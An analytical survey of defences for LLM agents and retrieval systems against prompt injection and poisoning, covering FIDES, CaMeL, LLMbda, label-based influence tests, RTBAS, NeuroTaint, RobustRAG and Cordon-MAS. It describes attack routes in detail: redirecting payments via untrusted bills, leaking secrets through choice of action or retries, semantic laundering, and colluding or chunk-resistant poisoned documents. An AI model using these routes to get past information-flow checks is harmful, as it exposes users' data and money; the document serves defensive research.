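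The paper's introduction reports that, with policy checks off, the extra machinery in FIDES reduces utility by only 6.3%. That figure is for o1, and the gap with GPT-4o was 23.7 percentage points. FIDES without checks still let some attacks through, so neither figure measures the utility lost by securing the planner. With checks on, FIDES had a task completion rate about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected basic planner with GPT-4o, and about 23 points lower with o1.

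Variable passing did much worse with o1, the stronger model, than with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had completed some tasks by guessing, for instance by recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings or reviews. The planner's instructions were to stop if it needed to see hidden data, and o1 may have followed them more often.

In the attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES when both ran without checks. With checks, none succeeded against any of the planners. FIDES's utility under attack stayed at about 50%, partly because the software notifies the planner when it blocks a call, so the planner can try something else.

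The benchmark's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, and the count fell to zero only after a manual review. For all the planners, Costa and colleagues excluded attempts that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and injections that changed only the wording of an answer. One such injection makes the agent recommend visiting a place the attacker has chosen. The effect resembles that of knowledge poisoning, and FIDES doesn't try to prevent it.

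The attacks were not tailored to FIDES, but this matters less than it did for the marking methods. Rewording an injection can fool a model but does not get it past the policy check, which depends only on labels. An adaptive attacker would instead look for harmful actions that the policy permits.

The results for each environment show how much a better model might help. An ideal planner should be able to complete all the data-independent tasks under these policies, so the share of tasks that are data-independent is a rough target. All figures are percentages.

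| Environment | Data-independent tasks | FIDES with o1 and checks | Basic planner with o1 and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95.0 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 90.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |
| Banking | 56.2 | 56.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 57.1 | 54.3 | 17.1 |

In the workspace and travel environments, a more capable model could still complete many more tasks. In banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 was already close to the target, so further gains would require changing the policies or labels. The exact match in banking is partly luck, because planners sometimes complete data-dependent tasks too. The basic planner did better in travel because the policy allows many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding text helped little.

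GPT-4o and o1 are now several generations old. Garby and colleagues measured CaMeL's loss of utility on newer models. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL's policy checks cut the share of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5%. FIDES has different policies, so its loss could be smaller, but CaMeL's result suggests that enforcing policies may still reduce utility on newer models.

### Instructions the user wants followed

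Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's task failures with GPT-4o were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Once the planner has read the file, its context is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment or update. The labels can't show whether the file holds a genuine notice from the user's landlord or a forged one.

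Whether a task is data-independent can depend on how the user words the request. Suppose a letter contains a new address. If the user says "change my address to the one in the letter", the task is data-independent, since a quarantined model can extract the address and the planner can pass it on without reading it. If the user says "do what the letter asks", the planner has to learn what action the letter calls for. A short list of options would help if the developer had anticipated the right action. But the letter might call for two payments, the second only if the first fails, and a choice from a short list can't express that.

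Passing on details that the planner hasn't read is also risky. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for sending money checked whether the planner had decided on the payment in a trusted context, but ignored the labels of the arguments. An attacker could therefore redirect a payment by changing the account number on a bill, which is the same weakness that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found in the dual-model pattern. Requiring trusted arguments would prevent this, but it would also block every payment whose details come from an untrusted bill.

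Garby and colleagues use endorsement for such cases. In their agent, Randori, the planner writes a program before seeing any outside data, and the program can specify which untrusted values to accept. If the user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the program can endorse those details and nothing else. On the banking tasks, endorsement raised Randori's utility from 62.5% to 75.0% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 54.2% to 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5, though the confidence intervals overlap widely because there were so few tasks. Across three models, Randori with endorsement resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Garby and colleagues warn that overusing endorsement could let injections through.

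In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, an agent got around the restriction by accident. The user wanted the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but the subject lines were hidden. It judged a large transaction suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the planner had read nothing untrusted. A real bank might hesitate to label the amounts trusted, since anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

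Labels could also improve search. In one workspace task, the user asked for a password reset link from the mailbox, and the planner returned the wrong one because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that uses labels to return only links from trusted addresses. It might also infer from the request which web domains are plausible. Such a search would select results by provenance as well as meaning, but it would miss a genuine link from an unfamiliar sender.

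### What explicit secrecy leaves out

The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues give is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of actions on the stored data. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two states of the data differ only in their secrets, so that an outsider can't tell them apart. Explicit secrecy requires that whenever the agent can carry out g from d₁,

d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

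The guarantee is that, for a given sequence of actions, changing the secrets doesn't change what the outsider can see. It doesn't cover what the outsider learns from the agent's choice of actions.

Suppose an agent reads Alice's private calendar and opens a restaurant's web page only if she is free on Friday. The page's address is public and was already stored in a variable, so the confidentiality policy allows the request. The restaurant receives no secret text, but the visit reveals that Alice is free.

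Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. The stronger property, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on anything the outsider sees. They argue that enforcing it would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions after any tool call that might have read a secret. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy. Their guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing.

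Explicit secrecy does not guarantee that an answer is correct. When the agent summarises three emails and sends the result to a colleague, one of the emails can contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. If the model complies, the planner will send the empty summary without detecting the manipulation, because sending a summary is the action the user requested. A policy could require trusted arguments, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

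### Two models with and without labels

Dongol examines how much protection comes from splitting an agent into two models and how much comes from the labels. The analysis uses relative security, a standard that compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys injected text. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two possible values of the user's private data, the attacker could also distinguish them in the reference agent, perhaps with a different message.

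This standard allows disclosures that the user intended. If an assistant sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains it through an injection gains nothing new, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked too.

Dongol applies the standard to an agent that reads Alice's private notes and an email from the attacker. A quarantined model receives both and drafts a reply, which the agent sends to the attacker. The honest reply would depend only on the email. The proofs, which Dongol checked by computer, cover three versions:

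- Without labels, the agent leaks. The injection can't make the quarantined model call a tool, but it can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the planner then sends.
- With labels, the reply is private because the model drafted it from private notes, and the software refuses to send it. This version is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the software also refuses the honest reply.
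- With the same labels and a plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, the agent leaks again. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but a hijacked model can use the choice between them to reveal a fact about the notes.

Dongol notes that the version that sends 1 or 0 would satisfy explicit secrecy, because the leak comes from the choice of action. CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels values according to the conditions they depended on, is meant to close this gap, but Dongol didn't model it. The secure version stops being secure if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for instance in an error message.

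FIDES might or might not stop the reply that quotes the notes, depending on its policy. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for sending email allowed a message to reach unauthorised readers if the planner's context was trusted when it decided to send the message. The planner in this example never reads the attacker's email, so its context stays trusted and the reply would go out with the notes in it. However, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded this way.

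With user approval, an agent can send an honest reply safely. In another of Dongol's cases, Alice approves the exact text of each reply, and the software sends only that text. An attacker who sees just the messages and their order learns nothing beyond what she approved, but one who can also time them precisely may learn something about her private data. Approving only the use of the email tool isn't enough, because an injected call can use up the approval before the honest reply is sent. Dongol's analysis covers only leaks, not injections that make an agent do harm without revealing anything.

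Garby and colleagues show that tracking labels through choices is easy to get wrong. In their example, a program starts with two variables, rich and tmp, both set to true:

1. If the secret account balance is above a threshold, the program sets tmp to false.
2. If tmp is still true, the program sets rich to false.
3. If rich is still true, the program sends an email to the attacker.

The attacker therefore receives an email exactly when the balance is above the threshold. In that case the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program executes an assignment to it, so `rich` remains public and the email passes the check.

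Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. They prove a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. This means that if two inputs differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer's chances of seeing each result must be compatible, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. A program can create its own quarantine by opening a separate conversation and clearing it, so the language doesn't need a fixed split between two models. They also prove that a program can't release secrets by endorsing untrusted data.

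The exception for programs that don't finish matters in practice. LLMbda stops a run when continuing would let a secret influence a public conversation, and stopping can itself reveal one bit. A single such leak is tolerable, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL retries failed runs in ordinary code that its labels don't cover, so an attacker could extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

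## Labelling an answer by the documents that influenced it

FIDES keeps its planner's context trusted by hiding untrusted text. A system can instead let the model read everything, then check whether the answer needed the untrusted documents. Suppose an assistant looks up New York's population and finds a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. Under the cautious rule that causes label creep, the answer is untrusted because the model read both pages. But the model could have answered "8.4 million" from the trusted page alone.

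*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and proposes giving an answer only the labels of the documents that influenced it.

### Testing an answer without the untrusted documents

With two labels, trusted and untrusted, the method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with all the retrieved documents in its context.
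2. The software removes the untrusted documents and measures how probable the model finds the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still almost as probable, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone.
4. The software returns the new answer with the trusted label and discards the original.

If the answer has become much less probable, it keeps the untrusted label.

To make "almost as probable" exact, let x be the prompt, C the full set of documents, L their joint label and y the original answer. For a more permissive label L′, let C′ be the documents whose labels are no more restrictive than L′. Then L′ is λ-similar to L if

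U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

U is the utility of the answer, and λ is the largest fall in utility that the developer will accept. Siddiqui and colleagues use negative perplexity as the utility. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

U = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose λ is 0.2 and perplexity is 2.0 with all the documents, which means that the tokens have a typical probability of 50%. If removing the untrusted documents raises perplexity to 2.1 (a typical probability of about 48%), utility falls by 0.1, which is less than λ, so the trusted label is allowed. If perplexity rises to 6.0 (about 17%), utility falls by 4.0, which is more than λ, so the label stays untrusted.

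Because perplexity averages over the whole answer, a long answer can pass the test even if one crucial word came from an untrusted document. Suppose a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 2.0, and removing the untrusted documents makes one token, the figure in a price, 100 times less probable. Perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/100), to about 2.09, which is within the tolerance. The new answer will have the correct label, but it may give a different price or none.

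Developers also have to tune λ for each kind of task. In the experiments, the labels were much less accurate when λ was too high or too low, and the best value was higher for news articles than for short factual records.

### Searching through more than two labels

With more labels, the software starts from the label of the full context and tests the labels one step more permissive. When a label passes, the software tests the labels one step beyond it. When a label fails, the software stops searching that branch.

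The search can return several labels. In one of the paper's examples, answering a question requires two people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Document A has both facts about the first person. Documents B and C each have one fact about the second person, and D has both. The model can answer either from A, B and C or from A and D. Neither combination has a more permissive label than the other, so the application has to choose.

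Abandoning a branch is safe only if utility is monotonic, meaning that adding documents never lowers it:

C₁ ⊆ C₂ implies U(y | x, C₁) ≤ U(y | x, C₂)

If this holds, no smaller set of documents can pass once a larger one has failed. The assumption sometimes fails for real models because irrelevant documents can make their output worse. A set might fail because it contains a misleading page, and the search would never test the smaller set without that page. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore call the search a heuristic in practice. When the search misses a label this way, the answer gets a more restrictive label than it needs.

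Testing each label takes another model call, and writing the new answer takes one more. If the labels form a single order, such as public, internal and secret, the search stops at the first failure. But if each of 14 documents has its own label, there are 16,384 (2¹⁴) combinations. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a design called kNN-LM, which computes the documents' contribution separately from the language model's predictions and then mixes the two. It needs only one extra model call per question, but its labels were much less accurate.

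Labelling an answer by the documents that influenced it is unnecessary if the developer knows in advance which label the answer must have, because the software can retrieve only documents permitted under that label. The method is useful when nobody yet knows where the answer will go, for instance if the system stores it for reuse or an employee may later forward it.

### Why a wrong estimate is safe

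An injected instruction can manipulate the original answer and therefore the perplexity test. It can't directly manipulate the new answer, because the model writes the new answer without seeing the injected text. If the test wrongly treats an untrusted document as unimportant, the new answer lacks that document's information but still has the right label. Siddiqui and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the label is right even though their estimate of influence can be wrong.

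The guarantee does not cover how the documents were retrieved. If untrusted pages pushed a trusted page out of the search results, the new answer will lack that page too, and the label will not reflect this influence. The choice of label can also leak information, which is another implicit flow. When some documents are secret and others public, the system produces a public answer only if the secret documents made little difference to it, so an outsider who sees that answer learns something about them.

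An attacker can also use the test to make the system less useful by adding distracting text that changes the original answer. The label may then stay untrusted, which could block a later tool call. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this attack.

### Results on three datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta.

| Dataset | Measure | 7B model | 70B model |
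|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal records | Found exactly the right set of labels | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| News articles | Improved the label where possible | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| Agent conversations | Improved the label where possible | 85% | 95% |

The personal records test had 64 questions, each with 14 separately labelled documents. The result reflects an extra step that removed labels with little average influence. Without that step, accuracy was about 81%. When asked which documents had influenced the answer, the smaller model identified the right set only 1.6% of the time and the larger one 12.7%.

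The news test paired 240 reliable articles with fake ones on similar subjects. With the smaller model, about 23% of the improved labels were too permissive, meaning that the answer depended on the fake article. The paper's summary says the method improved labels in at least half of cases on every dataset, but on this test it improved fewer than half with the larger model, and slightly fewer than half with the smaller model when an embedding search chose the articles.

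The agent test had 40 handwritten conversations in which a tool returned search results, emails or calendar entries. The baseline was the most restrictive label in the context. A more permissive label was possible in 20 conversations, and the abstract's "more than 85% of the cases" refers to these 20. Labelling by influential documents improved on the baseline in 17 of them (85%) with the smaller model and 19 (95%) with the larger one. Asking the model directly improved 45% and 80%, so that method worked much better with two labels than with thousands of combinations.

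In conversations where a better label was possible, rewriting the answers changed their similarity to a reference answer by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 20 conversations, leaving out the untrusted document lowered similarity by more than 0.3.

Only the agent test used answers the model had written. The other two tests scored reference answers, so they avoided errors that would occur in a real system. The datasets also contained no attacks designed to mislead the perplexity test.

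The method can't improve the label when only an untrusted document holds the answer. In one pair of news articles, the reliable one reports that Apple has released red iPhones, while the fake one lists five fruit-inspired colours. The system can give a trusted answer to a question about the new red phone, but not to one about the fruit colours. Raising λ would produce a trusted answer that omits the colours. Such cases were common in the news test, where a better label was possible for only 647 of 3,465 questions. A company searching a supplier's emails for a delivery date will often have the same problem, because the date appears nowhere else.

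A trusted source can solve this by repeating the information. If a university's IT administrator confirms a command found on an untrusted website, the model can answer from the administrator's message alone. The confirmation is a form of endorsement, so it doesn't show that the command is correct.

### RTBAS: hiding text before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) estimates influence before each step an agent takes. It divides the agent's history into labelled regions, such as a tool result or part of one. A screener predicts which regions the next step needs, and the software joins their labels. The software then hides every region whose label the joined label doesn't cover, and the model uses the remaining regions to choose its next action. If the policy forbids that action under the joined label, the software asks the user for approval.

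For example, a user might ask the agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted website, so RTBAS can't hide the page and still complete the task. Instead, it asks the user to confirm the purchase.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and lists the regions the next step needs. The other has the agent draft a response, then uses a small open model to calculate attention scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the draft. A trained classifier turns the scores into a yes or no for each region.

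As in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the model doesn't see the excluded text when it produces the final output. The user gets unnecessary requests for approval if the screener selects too many regions, and the agent may lack information it needs if the screener selects too few. Missing labels are more dangerous than either error because RTBAS treats unlabelled text as public and trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues instead recommend giving such text the most restrictive label.

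To measure label accuracy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping. They counted how often the label on a tool call exactly matched the categories of private data the call depended on.

| Method | Exactly correct labels |
|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 22.3% |
| Assume every call uses all private data | 56.7% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 57.3% |
| RTBAS with a model judge | 70.0% |

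The original table labels both RTBAS columns "LLM Judge", but the text attributes the 70% to the judge and the 57% to attention scores. Attention scores were therefore barely more accurate than assuming that every call used everything. They did reduce unnecessary approval requests from 29.7% of cases, when the system asked every time, to 16.2%, but the judge reduced them further, to 8.1%.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with attention scores. The loss was greatest on the Slack tasks, where the agent completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with attention scores. This was because many Slack tasks require acting on untrusted web pages. The test skipped actions that needed approval, so a user who approved the legitimate ones would have seen higher utility. The attention classifier's training data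 included 40 AgentDojo cases, which may have helped it on this benchmark.

Zhong and colleagues criticise the earlier method for needing 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of labels, while their screener needs one per step. That range assumes an exhaustive search. Siddiqui and colleagues say the number of calls never exceeds the number of labels in the lattice and is usually much smaller. On banking tasks, the RTBAS judge also raised the average cost from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

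### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the run

NeuroTaint, the tracker introduced in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines an agent's log after a run and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sensitive tool calls. It does not rerun the agent without the untrusted text, so its errors have different consequences from those of a method that does.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Produces output without the excluded text | Result of overlooking an influence |
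|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Change in perplexity | Yes | The answer may lack information |
| RTBAS | Model judge or attention scores | Yes | The agent may lack information |
| NeuroTaint | Text similarity, then a model judge | No | An untrusted influence goes unreported |

Sightline has the same weakness as NeuroTaint when it drops the label of an input that really did affect a tool call.

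For each source, NeuroTaint first checks whether the tool call contains a random marker that it added to the source, then whether the two share wording, and then whether their embeddings are similar. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained neutral text. This step is meant to catch a web page that makes the agent choose a different tool, even if none of the page's words appear in the call.

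The researchers built TaintBench to test this. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text is meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms.

| Error | Count | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flow | 10 | Paraphrase or delayed reuse made the text less similar |
| Missed flow | 3 | The source affected the choice of action but left little trace in the call |
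| False alarm | 14 | The output was on the same topic as the source |
| False alarm | 2 | One output came from the model's general knowledge, the other from an ordinary harmless run |

TaintBench included only 14 scenarios designed to test overlapping topics, and NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all of them. This matters for semantic retrieval because an answer will often resemble a retrieved document whether or not the model used it.

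TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was designed to do. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Some of the flows counted as missed were attacks that the stronger model had refused to carry out, so the drop doesn't show how many real flows NeuroTaint overlooked.

Testing a source's influence by removing it can also mislead. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts information as influential only if the answer changes without it, so a document that supports an answer the model would have given anyway doesn't count. NeuroTaint tests one source at a time, so if two planted pages contain the same instruction, each could appear harmless because the other would still cause the action. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem by removing all the documents above a given label together.

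Relying on a model's judgment of what influenced an output adds further uncertainty. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model judges that it would not. NeuroTaint relies on a similar judgment when text similarity finds no match.

### When rewriting removes a label

All these methods need correct labels on their inputs, but a text may lose its label if an agent summarises or paraphrases it first. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) calls this "semantic laundering". In its example, a message about a bug in the secret Project Titan becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A system that labels text by searching for the word "Titan" would label only the original message.

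That last version reveals little about the project, but a paraphrase can reveal far more. In one TaintBench scenario, a hidden instruction tells an agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a memo. The memo doesn't quote the note, but it still gives the patient's cancer diagnosis and treatment.

Regenerating an answer doesn't help once a source's original label has been lost. If a summary of an untrusted page is labelled trusted, Siddiqui and colleagues' method will keep the summary in the final context and label the answer trusted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar effect with a false claim that a software project had switched databases. A memory system that gave web content little weight resisted the claim when it came directly from the web. When the claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's label,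 the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Keeping the original untrusted label reduced the success rate to 0%.

Checking only for successful attacks can miss the loss of information about a source's authority. In one test in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on summarised memories succeeded only 8.3% of the time, but the laundering rate was 99.0%. Filtering by source after summarisation failed because the summaries no longer showed how much authority their sources had. As *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains, a later component may read a claim without being able to tell whether it came from outside data, the model's own inference or an authorised policy.

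Wu and Gong attach labels to a record of where information came from, and this record stays with the text when a model rewrites it. Each message carries a signed token that identifies its source and restrictions, and a message based on several sources inherits all their restrictions. On their own benchmark of 200 workflows, the system achieved an F1 score of 0.95, which fell to 0.53 without the tokens. But inheriting every restriction brings back label creep. Based on the reported precision and recall, the full system appears to have blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows.

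## Answering from extracted claims: Cordon-MAS

RTBAS and the method of Siddiqui and colleagues let the answering model read whichever documents remain after the check. In Cordon-MAS, a design published in May 2026, the answering model reads no retrieved documents. Other models read them first, turn them into short structured claims and discard the claims that look planted. Cordon-MAS mainly addresses knowledge poisoning, so it has to assess which statements are credible, which FIDES doesn't attempt.

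### RobustRAG: a separate answer from each passage

An earlier system, RobustRAG, limits the influence of a planted passage by dividing the retrieved passages into groups, having the model answer the question from each group alone, and then combining the answers (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*). A planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

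By default, each of ten passages forms its own group. In the keyword version of the method, the model answers from each passage or replies "I don't know". The software extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those whose count is at least

μ = min(αn, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and for short questions α is 0.2 and β is 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, μ is 2, so the software drops a name that only one passage gave. If only five do, μ is 1, so the software keeps a name that only one passage gave, whether it is true or planted. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

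For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. The simplest case is a vote on a multiple-choice question. If honest passages give six votes to the right answer and two to the runner-up, one planted passage can raise the runner-up only to three. For keywords, they check every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to survive.

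Using Mistral-7B on questions about recent news, the keyword version had a certified accuracy of 38%, meaning that for 38% of the questions no single planted passage could make the answer wrong. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. When the researchers planted one poisoned passage per question, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary RAG.

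The guarantee does not hold when five of the ten passages are planted, because useful honest passages can no longer outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues also left out questions whose answers combine several passages. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), samples groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines the results. If the sampling is random, only about 11% of the groups (6 of the 56 possible) would contain both texts needed for a two-part answer.

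### From a document to a claim card

Cordon-MAS passes the retrieved text through four roles. In the main tests, the same model, DeepSeek-Chat, played all of them.

1. The Extractor reads the documents and the question. For each relevant factual statement, it writes a claim card with an entity, a relation, an object, the number of the source document, and its confidence in the extraction.
2. The Auditor reads the cards but not the documents. It compares claims from different documents and certifies, rejects or sets aside each one.
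3. The Gate decides whether the certified claims are enough to answer the question. If they are too few or contradict each other, the system declines to answer.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the certified claims alone and cites them. Its instructions forbid it to add its own knowledge.

One test question concerned tracheids, the cells that carry water in plants. A planted document wrongly placed them in the phloem instead of the xylem. That claim became a card with the entity "tracheids", the relation "part of" and the object "phloem". The Auditor rejected it, and the Synthesizer answered from another card that tracheids are part of the plant body and transport water and minerals.

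The answer was safe but didn't mention the xylem. Ordinary RAG did mention it, despite having read the planted document. The Cordon-MAS paper notes that this success depended on what the model already knew and could not be relied on. Still, the example shows how much information a card can leave out. A card has no separate field for a condition or a reason, so these are kept only if the Extractor fits them into the object.

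### Influence and support

The Auditor's decision rests on a risk score:

R = I(1 − S)

I is the claim's influence, how much the answer would change without it. S is its support, the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with it. Both run from 0 to 1. The Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65 and certifies it if R is 0.45 or less. It treats anything in between as uncertain and withholds it from the Synthesizer.

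The table applies the formula to three invented claims.

| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim with little support | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Rejected |
| False claim in several colluding documents | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | Certified |
| True fact found in one document | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |

The true fact gets the worst score of the three, so the Auditor is likely to reject an important fact that a company has recorded in only one file. The formula also certifies any claim with an influence of 0.45 or less, however little support it has, so false details that barely affect the answer can pass.

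Support depends on a fairly crude comparison of claims. Two claims from different documents agree if they have the same entity, their relations match or belong to the same short list of synonyms, and their objects share more than half of their distinct words. If A and B are the two sets of words, the last condition is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| > 0.5

Under this rule, "12 per cent of adult patients" and "21 per cent of adult patients" count as agreeing because they share five of seven distinct words. "Energy expenditure" and "the body's energy use" mean nearly the same thing but don't count as agreeing, because they share only one of five. An attacker who controls several documents can repeat one phrase exactly, while honest authors will usually word the same fact differently.

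The Auditor's prompt also asks the model itself to estimate support and rate the risk, which may correct some of these errors. The prompt includes a slot for "clean reference claims", although the developers state that the system has no labels showing which documents are clean. If those claims came from documents known to be clean, the Auditor had help it wouldn't get in real use.

### The test against Confundo

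The main tests used poisoned text from Confundo, an attack designed to survive the processing that documents go through in a real system. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, note that many earlier attacks weaken when chunking cuts the planted text in two or when a user words the question differently. They trained a small model to write the poison, rewarding text that a search would return, that made another model give the attacker's answer, that still worked on rephrased questions, and that read fluently. To prepare for chunking, they cut each text at a random point and scored it by its better half:

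max(R(first half), R(second half))

Here R is the training reward, not the Auditor's risk score. On questions about the Harry Potter books, one planted text per question succeeded 88% of the time against a system built on Llama3-8B, compared with 54% for the next-best attack. The texts averaged about 31 words. Reranking the search results reduced the success rate only to 78%.

Cordon-MAS was tested on 50 questions from each of five datasets. An attack counted as successful if a model judged that the answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The model's verdicts matched those of human judges in 98 of 100 cases. The attack success rate was 27.5% for ordinary RAG and 2.1% for Cordon-MAS (5 of 241 answers). Counting only endorsements avoids treating a mere mention as a success, a problem Dahal and Xiong raised. But refusing to answer also counts as resisting the attack, so the success rate has to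 be read alongside the share of questions answered.

The number of planted documents per question is unclear. The developers describe the standard attack as one document per question, but the search returned 238 planted documents for the 50 SciFact questions, or nearly five each.

On average, the search returned 151 planted documents per dataset. The Extractor produced only 42 claims from them, and the Auditor certified about 7 of those. As the developers acknowledge, some claims may be missing because the Extractor failed to extract them, so a better Extractor could pass more poisoned claims to the later stages.

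When components were removed one at a time, the average attack success rate rose from 6% for the full system to about 29% without the Gate and 41% without the Auditor. Removing the Auditor didn't give the Synthesizer access to the documents, so keeping them out of its context did little by itself to stop false claims. The 41% was higher than the 27.5% for ordinary RAG, although the two experiments used different runs. One possible reason is that the Synthesizer may not use its own knowledge, which sometimes helps ordinary RAG avoid false answers.

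This weakens the developers' argument that the protection comes from information-flow control. Separation forces the attacker's statements through the Auditor, but the system still depends on the Auditor recognising them as false.

### Unanswered questions and facts from several documents

Cordon-MAS answered 60% of clean questions on average. On three of the five datasets, the developers checked whether the answers were correct. Multiplying the table's first two columns gives the share of all questions that it answered correctly.

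| Dataset | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall | Ordinary RAG, correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| NQ (search questions) | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58% | – | – | – |
| HotpotQA (multi-document) | 40% | – | – | – |

The developers estimate that Cordon-MAS answers about 49% of all questions correctly, against 53% for ordinary RAG. In their detailed results for the three datasets checked, ordinary RAG averages 60% and Cordon-MAS about 56%, so the gap is again about 4 percentage points. The difference varies widely by dataset: Cordon-MAS scores 18 points higher than ordinary RAG on SciFact and 27 points lower on NQ.

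The Cordon-MAS paper argues that its system fails by refusing to answer, which never misleads anyone, whereas ordinary RAG gives wrong answers without warning. That is a good reason to accept refusals in medicine or law, but for someone searching a mailbox for a booking number, a refusal may be no better than a failed search. Cordon-MAS also takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much, because each question needs three or four model calls.

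The 40% on HotpotQA reflects a limit of the design. The Extractor processes each document independently, but HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one. In the earlier harbour bridge example, the answer requires both the approval record and the staff list. An Extractor looking for statements about the approval could easily skip the staff list, because the list doesn't mention the bridge.

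Even if it wrote cards for both facts, no other document would support either fact. Removing either card would change the answer, so both would have high influence and the Auditor would probably reject them. Two planted documents that both named Peter Hall would support each other and could pass.

The developers suggest extracting claims from pairs of documents, so that the Extractor could connect the approval record to the staff list. But the Extractor would also read planted text together with every honest document, since a single planted document among ten would appear in nine of the 45 pairs. For RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues propose breaking a complex question into simpler ones. This would avoid the mixing, but answering each simple question would still depend on finding enough honest passages that answer it.

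### Colluding documents, false corrections and random samples

The developers designed three attacks against their own system. Audit bypass is the share of planted claims that got past the Auditor, and pipeline penetration is the share of attacks that got past every check.

| Attack | Audit bypass | Pipeline penetration |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that imitate the form of ordinary ones | 31.5% | 16.7% |
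| Conflicting evidence meant to confuse the Gate | 57.3% | 32.7% |
| Several documents that support the same false claim | 70.3% | 63.3% |

The Cordon-MAS paper also reports much lower attack success rates for the colluding documents, 8% on SciFact and 10% on NQ, but it calculates these by scaling the bypass rates rather than by counting the answers that endorsed the false claim. The paper acknowledges that if an attacker controls all the retrieved sources, nothing in them can distinguish collusion from real agreement. The Auditor would need outside information, such as a reliable record of who wrote each document.

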